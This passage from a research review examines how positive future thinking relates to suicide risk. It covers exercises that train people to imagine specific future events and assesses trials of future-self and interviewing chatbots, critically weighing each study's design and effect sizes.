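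A similar odds ratio matters much more where the starting risk is high. In a Scottish study described below, 25.6% of patients who had attempted suicide made another attempt or died by suicide within 15 months. Multiplying the odds for such a group by 1.95, the pooled odds ratio for attempts, raises the risk to 40%. A modest effect on hopelessness, whether from a therapy or a chatbot, could therefore make a large difference to patients who recently attempted suicide but almost none to the average user.

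The pooled studies are of little use for judging short-term danger. They followed people for nine years on average, whereas a clinician usually has to judge the next few days or weeks. Nearly all of them also treated hopelessness as a fixed trait, although it rises and falls. Among 59 outpatients who returned to Beck and colleagues' clinic for a second course of treatment, hopelessness scores on the two occasions had a correlation of only 0.51. The effect of a sudden loss of hope on short-term risk could be much larger than 1.98, or smaller.

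### When more hopes went with more attempts

Six years after the comparison with hopelessness, O'Connor and colleagues published a larger study. It complicates the earlier evidence, which seemed to favour helping suicidal people to think of more good things ahead. They recruited 388 patients at an Edinburgh hospital, usually within a day of a suicide attempt, and gave them the future thinking task along with questionnaires on depression, hopelessness and suicidal ideation. They then used national hospital and death records to follow the patients for the next 15 months. Of the 367 patients whose outcomes they could establish, 94 reached hospital after another suicide attempt or died by suicide. Five of the 94 died.

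The researchers took the new step of sorting each hope by its content. The table gives the average number of hopes per patient in the five most common categories.

| What the hope was about | Examples | Later attempt or suicide | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself alone | Being happy, getting better, being more confident | 1.45 | 0.95 |
| Other people | Seeing family, getting married | 1.31 | 1.55 |
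| Leisure | Holidays, sport | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| Achievement | Passing exams, a new job | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Money and home | Paying off debts, decorating | 0.32 | 0.53 |

Patients who attempted suicide again named more hopes about themselves alone than those who did not, but fewer in each of the other four categories in the table. Across all seven categories the researchers used, they averaged about 4.7 hopes and the others about 5.2. The total alone shows a small difference in the usual direction, but not the opposite difference in hopes about the patients themselves.

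The finding held when the researchers adjusted for previous attempts, suicidal ideation, hopelessness, depression, and hopes about achievement and money. Each extra hope about oneself multiplied the odds of another attempt by 1.25 (95% interval 1.07 to 1.44). A patient whose risk was otherwise 20% would have a risk of about 24% with one more such hope and 33% with three more. Hopelessness made no difference to the odds in this analysis (odds ratio 1.00).

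O'Connor and colleagues explain the result through entrapment, which means being unable to escape from defeating or stressful circumstances. The idea comes from a theory of suicide by Mark Williams, who co-wrote the study, in which a person becomes suicidal when they feel defeated and see neither escape nor rescue. For example, a man who has lost his job and his flat and now sleeps in his brother's spare room would be hopeless if he expected nothing better, but trapped if he badly wanted to get out and every attempt failed. A visit from his daughter on Sunday could act as a rescue, because it would give him a reason to get through the week.

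A hope such as "being more confident" might help a patient at first and harm him later. It has no date, and he cannot fulfil it with a single action such as buying a train ticket. If he is no more confident after six months, he may conclude that he never will be and feel more trapped than before. In hospital, patients with more hopes about themselves were slightly less hopeless and had slightly less suicidal ideation, which fits the idea that such hopes help at first.

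But the researchers did not measure entrapment, ask patients how attainable their hopes were, or check later whether any had come true. The theory can also fit almost any result, because more suicide attempts could be attributed to a lack of rescue in patients with few hopes and to unattainable hopes in patients with many. Testing it would require a separate measure of attainability.

O'Connor and colleagues consider two other explanations. One is that a passing mood produced both the hopes and the later risk, but they think this is unlikely because they controlled for mood at the start. The other, which they could not rule out, is that some patients' views of themselves swing between very high and very low, as happens in bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder. These patients might name many hopes on a good day and still be at high risk. Testing this would have required knowing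 the patients' diagnoses and giving them the task more than once.

Hopes about oneself may also partly reflect current troubles, since people rarely look forward to being healthy unless they are ill. The simplest version of this idea does not fit the data, because the number of such hopes had almost no relation to depression scores. Long-term physical illness might still explain some of the result, and the researchers did not adjust for it. Comparing seven categories also raises the risk of a chance finding. The main result would survive a standard correction for seven comparisons, but another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it heavily.

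Some evidence from younger people supports the entrapment account. *The relationship between daily positive future thinking and past-week suicidal ideation* (Kirtley, Lafit and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study in which feeling defeated and trapped was associated with suicidal ideation when adolescents had more positive future thinking. This seemed to be because the adolescents who felt more defeated and trapped produced more unrealistic hopes.

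If unattainable hopes are the problem, being able to drop one goal and find another should help. For *Hope and Hopelessness*, Huen, Ip and colleagues (2015) surveyed 2,106 adults in Hong Kong. They defined hope as the determination to reach goals combined with the ability to think of ways to reach them. Hopelessness was less strongly linked to suicidal ideation among people with more hope in this sense. They surveyed people only once, so the results cannot show which came first. O'Connor and colleagues advise clinicians to check whether a patient's hopes are attainable and help the patient let go of those that are not. An assistant that only encouraged a user to list more hopes would leave this out.

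The Edinburgh result is not evidence against episodic future thinking, because the future thinking task counts hopes that describe no event. "Being happy" is one such hope, and it would earn no episodic details in the recombination task. The patients who named many such hopes may have wished to be different without imagining any particular day when they would be.

### Anticipation and mood from day to day

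All the studies so far took place in clinics or relied on one-off tests, but people's expectations can change overnight. Kirtley and colleagues therefore studied anticipation in the daily lives of 722 twins and siblings aged 15 to 25, drawn from a general population study in Belgium. At the start, participants rated from 0 to 4 how much thoughts of ending their life had troubled them in the past week. Each morning for the next six days, an electronic device asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they were looking forward to the day.

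The 55 participants with recent suicidal ideation gave an average rating of 4.52, compared with 4.94 for the rest. Morning ratings were 0.30 points lower for each extra point of ideation. Mood explained part of this difference, because people who had felt good one day looked forward more to the next. After the researchers adjusted for the previous day's mood, the difference per point of ideation shrank to 0.19 but remained statistically significant.

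This difference is small, and suicidal ideation in the group was mostly mild. The researchers had also planned to study ideation and attempts over the past year, but too few participants had received those questions. Rating one's enthusiasm for today does not involve imagining a specific event, and nobody has established whether such ratings agree with the longer tasks. Most importantly, participants reported their suicidal ideation before they rated any of the mornings, so the study cannot show that a joyless morning is an early warning of ideation, though the researchers suggest testing this.

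Köse, Evans and O'Connor (2025), in *The relationship between positive future thinking, entrapment, defeat and death-related mental imagery*, deliberately changed people's mood. In a Glasgow laboratory, 30 adults who had ever seriously considered or attempted suicide, and 23 who had not, named things they were looking forward to in two future periods. They then read gloomy statements to slow, sad music for about ten minutes and repeated the task for two other periods. The researchers varied the order of the periods so distant ones did not always come last.

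Those with a suicidal history named an average of 5.8 good things beforehand and 4.2 afterwards. The other group's average fell from 8.3 to 7.3, which was not a statistically significant drop. Sadness rose equally in both groups, so the same change in mood seems to have reduced positive thoughts more in the first group. Current depression did not explain the difference.

The experiment by Köse and colleagues does not support their claim that minor changes in mood can have "a potentially catastrophic effect" on people with a suicidal history. The extra loss was about two-thirds of one answer, and the researchers did not test whether suicidal ideation rose with it. Everyone heard the sad music, and no group repeated the task in a neutral mood, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from sadness and how much from tiredness or boredom.

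The number of good things people named did not correlate significantly with how trapped they felt or how much suicidal ideation they reported. Köse and colleagues suggest that positive future thinking may change how easily entrapment leads to suicidal ideation, rather than affecting ideation directly. Their sample of 53 participants was too small to test this well, but they conclude from this idea that improving positive future thinking alone may not change entrapment or suicidal ideation.

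### Whether raising future thinking would lower the risk

Having little to look forward to could make a person suicidal, or becoming suicidal could take away a person's hopes. Unemployment, illness or a death in the family could also cause both. The follow-up studies partly address this problem by measuring hopes first, but a person's troubles usually began before the first test, and researchers can adjust only for those they have measured. The Glasgow experiment manipulated mood rather than hopes, so it gives some reason to think that sadness shortens the list of hopes but no evidence on the effects of lengthening it.

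Only a randomized trial can show whether helping patients with their future thinking reduces later suicide attempts. MacLeod and Tata took a first step in *Recovery of Positive Future Thinking Within a High-Risk Parasuicide Group*, a study of 34 patients who had harmed themselves. Patients given a brief psychological treatment improved more in positive future thinking than those given the usual care. A more recent pilot, described in *A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self*, uses virtual reality for people who struggle to come up with hopeful thoughts on their own, but it was designed to test whether the method is feasible and acceptable.

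Both trials are far too small to detect an effect on attempts. A trial would need nearly 900 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a valuable reduction in the Edinburgh patients' rate of repeat attempts, such as from 25.6% to 20%. It would also have to record what patients hoped for, because a treatment that mostly added hopes like "being more confident" could raise positive future thinking and, if the entrapment account is right, increase the risk of another attempt.

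Smaller trials can measure suicidal ideation instead of attempts because it is far more common. But an improvement in one may not carry over to the other. Qiu, Klonsky and Klein followed 142 depressed patients for ten years and reported their finding in the title of their paper, *Hopelessness predicts suicide ideation but not attempts*. The pooled studies link hopelessness to both, so this result may not hold generally. Even so, a treatment or an assistant that made people more hopeful could reduce how often they think about suicide without changing how often they attempt it.

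## Experiments that train future thinking without AI

Researchers need a way to improve future thinking before they can test whether better future thinking protects people. Psychologists have tried exercises that take four minutes and courses that take three hours. Participants usually take the tests afterwards without help, so the results are evidence of how well they can imagine the future on their own. The results also give a rough idea of how much improvement researchers could find in a study of AI assistants.

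### Practising on a film of a kitchen

The best-known exercise, the episodic specificity induction, asks people to recall a short video in detail and does not mention the future. *Remembering the past and imagining the future* (Madore and Schacter, 2015) describes the procedure. A participant watches two people doing routine things in a kitchen, then does a brief unrelated task. The experimenter tells her that she is the chief expert on the video and asks her to close her eyes and picture the room. She reports everything she can remember about the room, including the objects and how they were arranged, then about the people and their clothes, and finally about their actions, in order. If she mentions that the man brought in flowers, the experimenter asks her to say more about the flowers. After about four minutes, she starts the test, in which she imagines events in her own future.

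The questions come from the Cognitive Interview, a method for helping eyewitnesses remember more. If remembering and imagining share mechanisms, as the recombination theory holds, practice recalling the details of a kitchen should also help people imagine next May. Schacter and Madore think the exercise gets people into the habit of looking for specific details, at least for a while. If so, it changes how they approach the next task but may not make them more capable.

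Talking at length to an experimenter might itself make people readier to talk, so some participants give their general impressions of the same video as a comparison. *Memory Specificity Training for Depression and Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* contrasts "What color hair did the woman have?" with "Did you like the video?" Other participants do sums instead, in case talking about impressions makes people vaguer, which would make the induction look more effective than it is.

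Madore, Gaesser and Schacter reported the original experiments in *Constructive episodic simulation* (2014). After the induction, people gave more episodic details about past and future events, but their descriptions of pictures did not change. The 2015 experiment, with 32 young adults, used a more demanding control task. Participants saw the name of an object, thought of a larger and a smaller one, put all three in a sentence and defined them. This requires searching memory, but not for personal events. The induction again added episodic details to remembered and imagined events but did not affect the control task.

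Jing, Madore and Schacter (2016), in *Worrying About the Future*, applied the induction to people's real worries. Twenty-five students each listed 30 of them, on subjects such as health, money and careers. In later sessions they read the beginning of a story about one of their worries, along with the happy ending they hoped for, and had five minutes to type the steps in between. After the induction they wrote about four more useful steps and 14 more episodic details per problem than after a session of sums. The effect on details was large, with a Cohen's d of 1.30. (Cohen's d is a difference divided by a standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.)

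The students' anxiety about these worries also fell by about half a point more, on a nine-point scale, after the induction than after the sums. This result is weaker than it looks, because the published statistics imply that anxiety about the worries used after the induction started about a third of a point higher. It therefore had more room to fall, and it ended almost equal for the two sets of worries. A second experiment, with a stricter control exercise, found preliminary signs of better mood.

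The effect of a single induction is unlikely to last, and some of the experiments depend on it wearing off. Madore and Schacter's participants did the induction in one part of a visit and a control exercise in the other, with a five-minute break between them. For the half who did the induction first, a lasting effect would also have raised their scores in the control part and hidden some of the difference between the two conditions.

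### A small gain in adolescents

Goger and colleagues tried the induction on 176 adolescents, 126 of whom had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. In the recombination task, each adolescent imagined one happy and one unhappy future event, went through a ten-minute version of the induction and then imagined two more events. The second pair contained more episodic details (d = 0.20), but the number of non-episodic details did not change.

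| Average episodic details per future event | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts in the past year | 30.0 | 31.7 |
| No suicidal thoughts | 32.2 | 36.4 |

The adolescents with suicidal thoughts gained fewer than two details, and the others gained about four. The difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to think the exercise would help suicidal adolescents catch up.

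Even the small overall gain may not reflect better imagining. The study had no control exercise, so some of the gain could have come from doing the task a second time. Descriptions of pictures also grew slightly (d = 0.13, or 0.15 without one unusual participant), and there was no statistical evidence that the gain was specific to episodic details of future events. Memories, which the induction should have helped most directly, became no more detailed. Goger and colleagues suggest that memories had little room to improve because they were already more detailed than the imagined events. The adolescents answered questionnaires three and six months later but did not repeat the imagining task, so it is unknown how long the gain lasted.

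### Two sessions of practice

In longer courses, people practise imagining future events. The psychologist David Hallford and colleagues developed Future Event Specificity Training, which consists of two 90-minute group sessions. The trainer gives a cue word, such as "bike", and participants describe a future event it suggests. Someone who begins with "I'd like to cycle more" might work towards describing a hilly ride with a friend next Saturday. The trainer praises details, asks for more and directs attention to how the event would feel.

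*The potential of Future Event Specificity Training (FEST) to decrease anhedonia* (Bogaert, Hallford and colleagues, 2024) tested an online version of FEST on 155 Belgian students, about half of whom were on a waiting list. In the tests, students responded to new cue words without a trainer. Those who had taken the course were much more likely to describe a specific event (d = 1.03), and the difference was nearly as large two weeks later (d = 0.89). If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.89 puts the average trained student ahead of about 81% of untrained ones. The gain lasted even though many students had largely stopped practising. Of those who answered a question about the second week, only 38% had practised on at least a few days.

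This is better evidence of a gain in unaided ability than any single induction provides, but the test closely resembled the training. The course teaches people to answer cue words with specific events, and the test counts how often they do so. One of the trainers also scored the answers, and a second rater checked only some of the answers given before the course.

The students' depressive symptoms and anhedonia (difficulty feeling pleasure or interest) did not reliably improve. The students also did not reliably expect more pleasure from the events they imagined. Bogaert and colleagues point out that most of the students were not depressed and already expected a lot of pleasure, so there was little room for change.

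The course did more in an earlier trial by Hallford's team with 177 adults who had depression and anhedonia. Three months afterwards, 38% of the trained participants who replied still met the criteria for a depressive episode, compared with 65% of those who had no training. The trained participants also expected more pleasure from future events. But they did not name significantly more things they were looking forward to, so the course did not clearly increase positive future thinking. Only 37 of the 93 people assigned to the course replied at three months, and those it had not helped may have been less likely to reply.

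The comparison group had no sessions, so some of the benefit could have come from spending time in a supportive group. *A cluster randomized controlled platform trial comparing group MEmory specificity training (MEST)* tested a related course, which trains people to recall specific memories, against group education and supportive counselling in 62 people with major depression. The course made memories more specific than counselling did, and most of the advantage remained three months later (d = 0.88, then 0.74). But depressive symptoms fell about equally in both groups. If training in future thinking works the same way, it could improve people's ability to imagine events without relieving depression any better than counselling does.

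### Imagining next year and waiting for the money

Other experiments study what happens when people imagine their future, without trying to improve their ability to do it. Delay discounting is the tendency to value a reward less the longer the wait for it. A common formula is V = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth today and k is how steeply the person discounts. If the least a woman would accept today in place of $100 in 12 months is $60, her k is about 0.056 per month. If the least she would accept is $70, her k is about 0.036.

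In a typical experiment, participants first describe events they expect at various future times. They then choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later while the screen shows reminders of those events. In 2022 Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit pooled 174 results from 48 articles and found that imagining future events made people more willing to wait, with an average effect of 0.44 on a scale similar to Cohen's d (95% interval 0.33 to 0.55). The effect was stronger when the imagined events were positive and vivid.

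*Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (Dubois, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that imagining the future helps less when people have trouble forming vivid mental images. It also reports that depressed people imagine the future in less detail than others and discount delayed rewards more steeply. Depressed people may therefore have the most to gain from the reminders but also the most trouble using them. However, the review found no study that measured both discounting and future thinking in the same depressed people.

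Willingness to wait while a reminder is on the screen is also weak evidence that people will think of the future without one. A phone could supply reminders in daily life, and *Episodic Future Thinking as Digital Micro-interventions* (2023) describes an app for this purpose. Fourteen people used it for 14 days, which showed that they were willing to use it but not how it affected them.

### When a pleasant picture reduces effort

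Vivid, positive imagining can also backfire. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen distinguishes between expecting success and fantasising about it. In her 2002 study with Doris Mayer, graduates who expected to find a job tended to do well. Two years later, those who had often fantasised about landing one had sent fewer applications, received fewer offers and earned less. These were correlations, and people who were avoiding their job search may have fantasised more. But Heather Kappes and Oettingen later found in experiments that idealised fantasies left people feeling less energetic. Their explanation is that people enjoy the success in advance and so feel there is less left to do.

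Oettingen's remedy is mental contrasting. The office worker who wants to become a nurse would first picture the best result, perhaps her first shift as a qualified nurse. She would then picture her main inner obstacle, such as her habit of giving up on studying when she is tired. The order matters because she has to see the obstacle as standing between her and the future she has just imagined. Many versions add an if-then plan, such as "if I'm too tired to study after dinner, I'll do twenty minutes before work". A 2021 meta-analysis by Wang, Wang and Gai estimated that mental contrasting with such plans has a modest average effect on reaching goals, with an effect size of about 0.34.

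Mental contrasting strengthens people's commitment to a goal if they think they can overcome the obstacle, but people who doubt they can tend to let the goal go. Letting go could help the Edinburgh patients who had many hopes about themselves, if unattainable hopes were what trapped them. But a very hopeless person might give up an attainable goal because they think it is out of reach.

What people imagine seems to matter at least as much as how vividly they imagine it. In a 1999 experiment by Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor, students who pictured themselves studying for an exam did better than students who pictured getting a good mark. A scene of studying in the library might contain as many episodic details as a scene of a graduation ceremony, so counting details would not distinguish the two.

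Brief positive imagining may still help depressed people feel more in control. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) had 187 students list their goals and then do one of four tasks. One group repeatedly spent 15 seconds picturing themselves achieving their goals, a second pictured unrelated pleasant events, a third pictured neutral scenes, and a fourth searched for rotated letters. Among students with more depressive symptoms, both kinds of positive imagining raised their sense of control over their goals. Ten minutes later, only those who had pictured unrelated pleasant events still felt the benefit. Neither kind of imagining made the goals seem more likely or more important, and Anderson and colleagues did not measure whether students worked harder towards them.

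### Supplying the picture in virtual reality

Nearly all these exercises require people to come up with the images themselves. Margaret Webb and Jean-Louis van Gelder argue that this limits how much the exercises can help people with depression or suicidal ideation. People with depression tend to have vague, negative memories and less mental effort to spare for combining them into a good future. Even when prompted, they produce fewer good possibilities and picture them less vividly. Webb and van Gelder propose using virtual reality to give them a vivid experience of a future, which they could later remember instead of constructing one themselves.

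*A virtual-reality based intervention on thoughts of the future self* describes a planned pilot trial of this idea, called FutureU for Mental Health. The researchers plan to recruit 60 people aged 18 to 24 with at least mild depressive symptoms. All of them will make a plan for coping with difficult emotions and list things that make life worth living, and 40 will also have two sessions in virtual reality.

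In one session, the participant sits across from a distressed avatar of herself a week from now and uses her coping plan to comfort it. The avatar's face becomes neutral after two coping statements and slightly happy after three. She then takes the avatar's place, hears her own words played back and sees its face brighten in a mirror. The other session is set ten years ahead, in a futuristic office where she and the therapist both look older. The therapist asks her to recall something good from "the past ten years", chosen from her own list, and prompts her for details. She takes home a recording and a picture of her older self.

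The headset supplies the older face and the office, but the participant still has to imagine the event, so the therapist acts much like an assistant that asks questions. Because no group gets the therapist's questions without the headset, the study cannot separate their effects. Any improvement in the treated participants may come from the conversation rather than the headset.

The main measures of future thinking are also ratings. Participants rate how vividly they can picture themselves and a set of future scenarios, before the sessions and up to three months later. Such ratings can miss a serious deficit, as they did in the amnesic patients. Without a count of the details participants produce alone, a good result would not show that borrowed images had improved their own ability to imagine the future. The trial also excludes people who give the most severe answer to a question about suicide,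 so it will not test the argument on people in the deepest despair. The protocol, published in November 2025, contains predictions but no results.

An earlier virtual-reality pilot found a change in people's outlook but did not test their ability to imagine the future. In Habak, Bennett and colleagues' *Edge of the Present* (2020), 79 people, most of whom had sought help for their mental health, explored a bare room while wearing a headset. When they opened its door, they saw mountains, rainforest or a tropical beach, with a warm breeze. After ten minutes, their average score on the Beck Hopelessness Scale had dropped from 5.3 to 3.4. The study had no comparison group, and participants filled in the scale straight after leaving the room. They had not pictured any event in their own lives, so the drop may reflect little more than their enjoyment of the experience.

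### What would count as a realistic gain

A short course can realistically aim to get people to describe specific future events more often, without prompts, for some weeks afterwards. Hallford's training has done this in students and in depressed adults, with some effects still present at three months. This is a narrower improvement than getting better at planning a life. Someone who can describe a Saturday ride when given the word "bike" may still be unable to work out how five years of nursing would affect her marriage.

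Researchers could test whether the gain is broader by giving trained people the recombination task, a picture to describe, and something to plan that the course never covered. They would also need to test whether people imagine specific events without being asked to, for example when a manager offers them a promotion. Studies have mostly compared courses of this kind with waiting lists or no training, so it is unclear whether three hours with a trainer improve imagination more than three hours of writing in a journal.

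Clinical benefits are less certain still. Goger and colleagues note that more detailed future thinking could increase suicidal ideation as well as reduce it, although they consider an increase unlikely. The adolescents in their study came to imagine both happy and unhappy events in more detail. Imagining a feared event in detail could help someone prepare for it or make it more distressing. To tell which happens, a trial would need to track suicidal ideation for months and include people who are currently suicidal, since Goger and colleagues included anyone who had had such thoughts in the past year.

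## Trials of chatbots that help people picture their future

Chatbots that help people picture their future have two main designs. A future-self chatbot plays the user's older self and tells her how her life turned out. An interviewing chatbot helps her build a future scene herself by asking what happens, where and with whom. If the office worker who is considering nursing described her hopes to a future-self chatbot, it might tell her about a patient it "remembers" sitting with all night. An interviewing chatbot would probably give her more practice at imagining, but the future-self chatbot's story may make her feel closer to the nurse she could become.

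In trials of both designs, researchers have mostly measured people's mood, choices and sense of connection to their future selves, rather than how well they could later imagine a new event without the chatbot.

### A chat with oneself at sixty

Most of the future-self chatbots described here build on a system that Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues developed for people aged 18 to 30 and described in *Future You* (2024). The user first answers a long questionnaire about the people who matter most to her, a low point, a turning point and something she is proud of. She then describes the career, finances, family and daily life she would like at 60. She uploads a photograph, and an image-editing model adds wrinkles and white hair.

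Next, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, turns the user's answers into a life story. In the paper's example, a user hopes to teach high school biology in Boston, and the model generates a retired teacher's memories of helping a struggling student pass and taking a class to a nature preserve. Finally, the user chats with this character, whose profile picture is the aged portrait. The character mentions early on that the user's future may turn out differently, then reminisces, using phrases such as "when I was your age".

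The user therefore supplies the hopes and the model most of the events. Pataranutaporn and colleagues see this as an advantage, because older exercises, such as writing letters to oneself, rely on imagination, which varies from person to person. On the displacement account, however, the model is doing the part of the work that people most need to practise.

The researchers recruited 400 people online and kept 344 after excluding those who failed attention checks or had technical problems. Of these, 73 used the full Future You system and chatted for 10 to 30 minutes. Another 103 talked to a generic chatbot, 76 filled in the questionnaire without chatting to an older self, and 92 only completed the surveys everyone took before and after. Anxiety fell by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale with Future You and by 0.12 with the generic chatbot. Future self-continuity rose by 0.42 points with Future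 You and by 0.06 with the generic chatbot.

The effect sizes below are the differences between groups divided by the standard deviation of the changes. They are not strictly comparable with a Cohen's d based on the standard deviation of people's raw scores.

| Future You compared with | Reduction in anxiety | Gain in future self-continuity | Gain in vividness (one part of continuity) |
|---|---|---|---|
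| Surveys only | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Questionnaire without the chat | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Generic chatbot | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Two of these differences were not statistically significant: anxiety between Future You and the generic chatbot (p = 0.059), and vividness between Future You and the questionnaire. People who only filled in the questionnaire rated their future selves 0.33 points more vivid afterwards, compared with 0.47 for those who also had the chat. Much of the chat group's gain may therefore have come from writing about their hopes.

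The chat had a clearer effect on how similar people felt to their 60-year-old selves. Their ratings rose by 0.58 points with Future You and 0.13 with the questionnaire. This difference is less surprising given that the developers had instructed the character to point out similarities between its goals and the user's. Future You had no significant effect on optimism, self-esteem or concern for future consequences. Only the generic chatbot group had a significantly larger rise in sense of agency than the surveys-only group.

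The uneven group sizes are another problem. If about 100 people started in each group, exclusions removed around a quarter of Future You's users and almost none of the generic chatbot's, so the remaining groups may not be comparable. The published test for anxiety also implies 380 participants rather than 344. Everyone gave their final ratings straight after the session, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted. Participants also rated vividness themselves, and this kind of measure did not detect the amnesic patients' deficit.

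### Adding a voice, a face and an alternative life

Hearing a story about one's future might help more if it is told in one's own voice. In a second paper titled *Future You*, Albrecht, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this with 92 adults in the United States, 23 in each of four groups. One group exchanged text messages with their older selves, another heard a clone of their own voice, and a third watched their aged portrait talk. The control group spoke with a chatbot that had a neutral voice and face. All the conversations used the language model Claude 4 and lasted about seven to ten minutes.

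After adjustment for starting scores, the text group scored 0.60 points higher than the control group on future self-continuity, the talking-portrait group 0.74 points higher and the cloned-voice group 0.76 points higher. The three versions did not differ significantly. The groups were small, so the trial could have missed a modest advantage for the talking portrait or cloned voice, but its results do not justify paying for either.

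After adjustment, the groups did not differ significantly in hope, motivation or any of the other feelings measured, although according to the paper's abstract the future-self chatbots also improved emotional well-being and motivation compared with the control. Hope, for example, rose significantly in each future-self group but not in the control group, which doesn't show that it rose significantly more than in the control group. Albrecht and colleagues tested people only once after the conversation. Their claim that newer language models do this job much better is based on another model's grades of conversations with five simulated participants.

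A later trial had a more demanding comparison. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people aged 18 to 28 to name a decision they were facing, such as whether to apply to law school or medical school. The control group thought the decision over as they normally would, without a chatbot, and clicked a button when they were ready. A second group met an avatar of themselves 30 years on who had taken one of the two options. A third group met one avatar for each option, and a fourth also met an avatar who had taken a third option that the model made up.

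Future self-continuity rose by 0.36 points among the people who thought alone and by 0.32 to 0.51 points in the avatar groups. The gains did not differ significantly. Answering the questions a second time is unlikely to explain the gain among people who thought alone, because scores did not change in the 2024 trial's survey-only group. The benefit over a generic or neutral chatbot in the earlier trials may therefore have had little to do with AI. People who thought about their own lives did better than people who had no particular reason to, and a few minutes of thinking alone may have worked about as well as an avatar.

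The avatars did influence choices. The third avatar represented an option the model had made up, which for someone torn between medicine and engineering might be becoming a professor of bioengineering. Eight of the 40 people who met this avatar ended up preferring its option, while only one of the 37 controls moved to something outside their original two. A large difference was expected because nobody offered the controls a third option, but it is still striking that a fifth of the people who met the avatar came to prefer a life plan they had only just encountered.

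Across the trial by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people who changed their minds reported weaker intentions to follow through. Every avatar described the best realistic version of its life, which gave participants little practice at spotting what might go wrong. The researchers report in their abstract that meeting a single avatar significantly shifted people towards its option, but the two results (18% against 8%, and 15% against 5%) fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

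### Writing the reply or receiving it

A small study in South Korea provides the most direct comparison between imagining a future and having a model imagine it. For *Letters from Future Self*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 36 students and recent graduates who were choosing a career. Each participant spent five minutes writing a profile of themselves three years in the future, 15 minutes writing a letter to that future self and five minutes imagining being that future self. For the last 15 minutes, 12 people wrote a reply from their future self, 12 received a reply written by GPT-4o, and 12 chatted with a simulated future self. All 36 participants then rated the exercise.

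| Average rating out of 7 | Wrote the reply | Received a letter | Chatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to picture the future | 5.83 | 6.00 | 4.58 |
| Felt immersed in it | 5.42 | 6.50 | 4.50 |
| Satisfied with the exercise | 5.88 | 6.38 | 5.21 |

People who received a letter were significantly more satisfied than those who wrote one. But people in all three groups reported clearer career goals, less career stress and a more vivid picture of their future, and these improvements did not differ significantly between groups. The average vividness rating rose from 4.00 to 5.24 and was still 4.94 a week later. Future self-continuity rose from 5.19 to 5.69 but fell back to 5.33 a week later.

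This does not establish that receiving a letter is as good as writing one. A simple comparison of two groups of 12 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is about 1.2 standard deviations or more. Everyone had also spent 25 minutes on their own picture of the future before the groups' tasks differed, which would tend to hide the effect of the last 15 minutes. Because every group did the exercise, some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions again.

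It can be hard to tell from the interviews who supplied a detail. One aspiring journalist said the AI's letter turned a vague wish into a detailed vision, including how to get the job and which hobbies to take up. Yet the published extract mostly repeats details the participant had supplied, such as sleepless nights at work and drawing to relieve stress. People who wrote their own replies found the exercise harder. One struggled because three years ahead felt too abstract, although another finished with a clear picture of a working day.

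Some participants wanted predictions. One asked how long it would take to pass an exam, and the chatbot replied that two years should be enough, though it had very little basis for that estimate. Another wished it would simply say what to do. Jeon and colleagues worry that users may treat such a character as a fortune-teller, so they propose offering several future selves with different lives.

### A chatbot that asks for the details

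EFTeacher, an interviewing chatbot built on GPT-4 Turbo, lets the user choose the events. Ahmadi, Stuart and colleagues designed it to help people write the kind of reminders that have reduced delay discounting in earlier experiments (*AI-Powered Episodic Future Thinking*, 2025). Clinicians can draw out good reminders in an interview, but their time is expensive, and people who fill in a form alone often write something too short or off topic.

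The chatbot first explains that the user should choose a future event she looks forward to and can picture vividly. The event should fit within 24 hours, and she should describe it in the present tense, as if it were happening. After showing her good and bad examples, the chatbot asks for an event one month away, then asks where she is, who is with her, what they are doing and how she feels. If an answer is incomplete or irrelevant, it asks again. It combines her answers into a text of three or four sentences, which she can edit until she accepts it. It then repeats the process for later dates, up to ten years ahead.

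The user recalls, chooses and describes, and the model writes the final story. It is hard to tell how much the model's writing contributed. One participant felt they had come up with every story themselves and the chatbot had only elaborated, but was also impressed by "the small details it would come up with". Another, who had struggled to imagine anything ten years away, said it helped connect some scattered thoughts.

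Ahmadi and colleagues tested the chatbot EFTeacher on 25 adults with obesity, out of 346 they had invited by email. In a single session, participants used it to write texts about events on seven future dates, then rated the texts and the chatbot's usability. Usability averaged 90 out of 100, and typical ratings for how vivid, important, exciting and likeable the events were came close to the maximum of 5. Participants had the chatbot's help in describing these events and had just approved every text they rated. The study had no comparison group, did not measure discounting, eating or weight, and did not ask participants to imagine another event without help.

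Such a test would have been easy to add, and participants may have been ready for it, since several complained that the chatbot kept asking for the same details. The team plans to cut the dates from seven to four, which should make the session less tedious. With a scaffolding approach, the team would instead take the boredom as a sign that users had learned the questions, and let them describe the last few events without the chatbot's questions.

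*Prompting the Future* describes an AI-guided imagining app and reports that intrinsic motivation rose among 12 people over six days. This is encouraging for an early version but far too little evidence to show that the app caused the change. Designers also cannot assume that asking questions is harmless. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026) analyse a career-reflection trial, discussed later in this report, in which people ended up more doubtful after talking to a chatbot than after a written survey.

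### Both designs in one trial

Enkmann, Beermann and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial, reported in *Chatbot-Based Future-Thinking Interventions For Reducing Impulsivity and Promoting Healthier Dietary Choices*. They randomly assigned 381 people to a future-self chatbot, a chatbot that guided them through future-thinking exercises, or control groups with and without an activity. They preregistered the trial, recording their plans before collecting the results. Neither chatbot affected impulsivity or food choices, but the guided exercises showed some promise in making the future feel more relatable.

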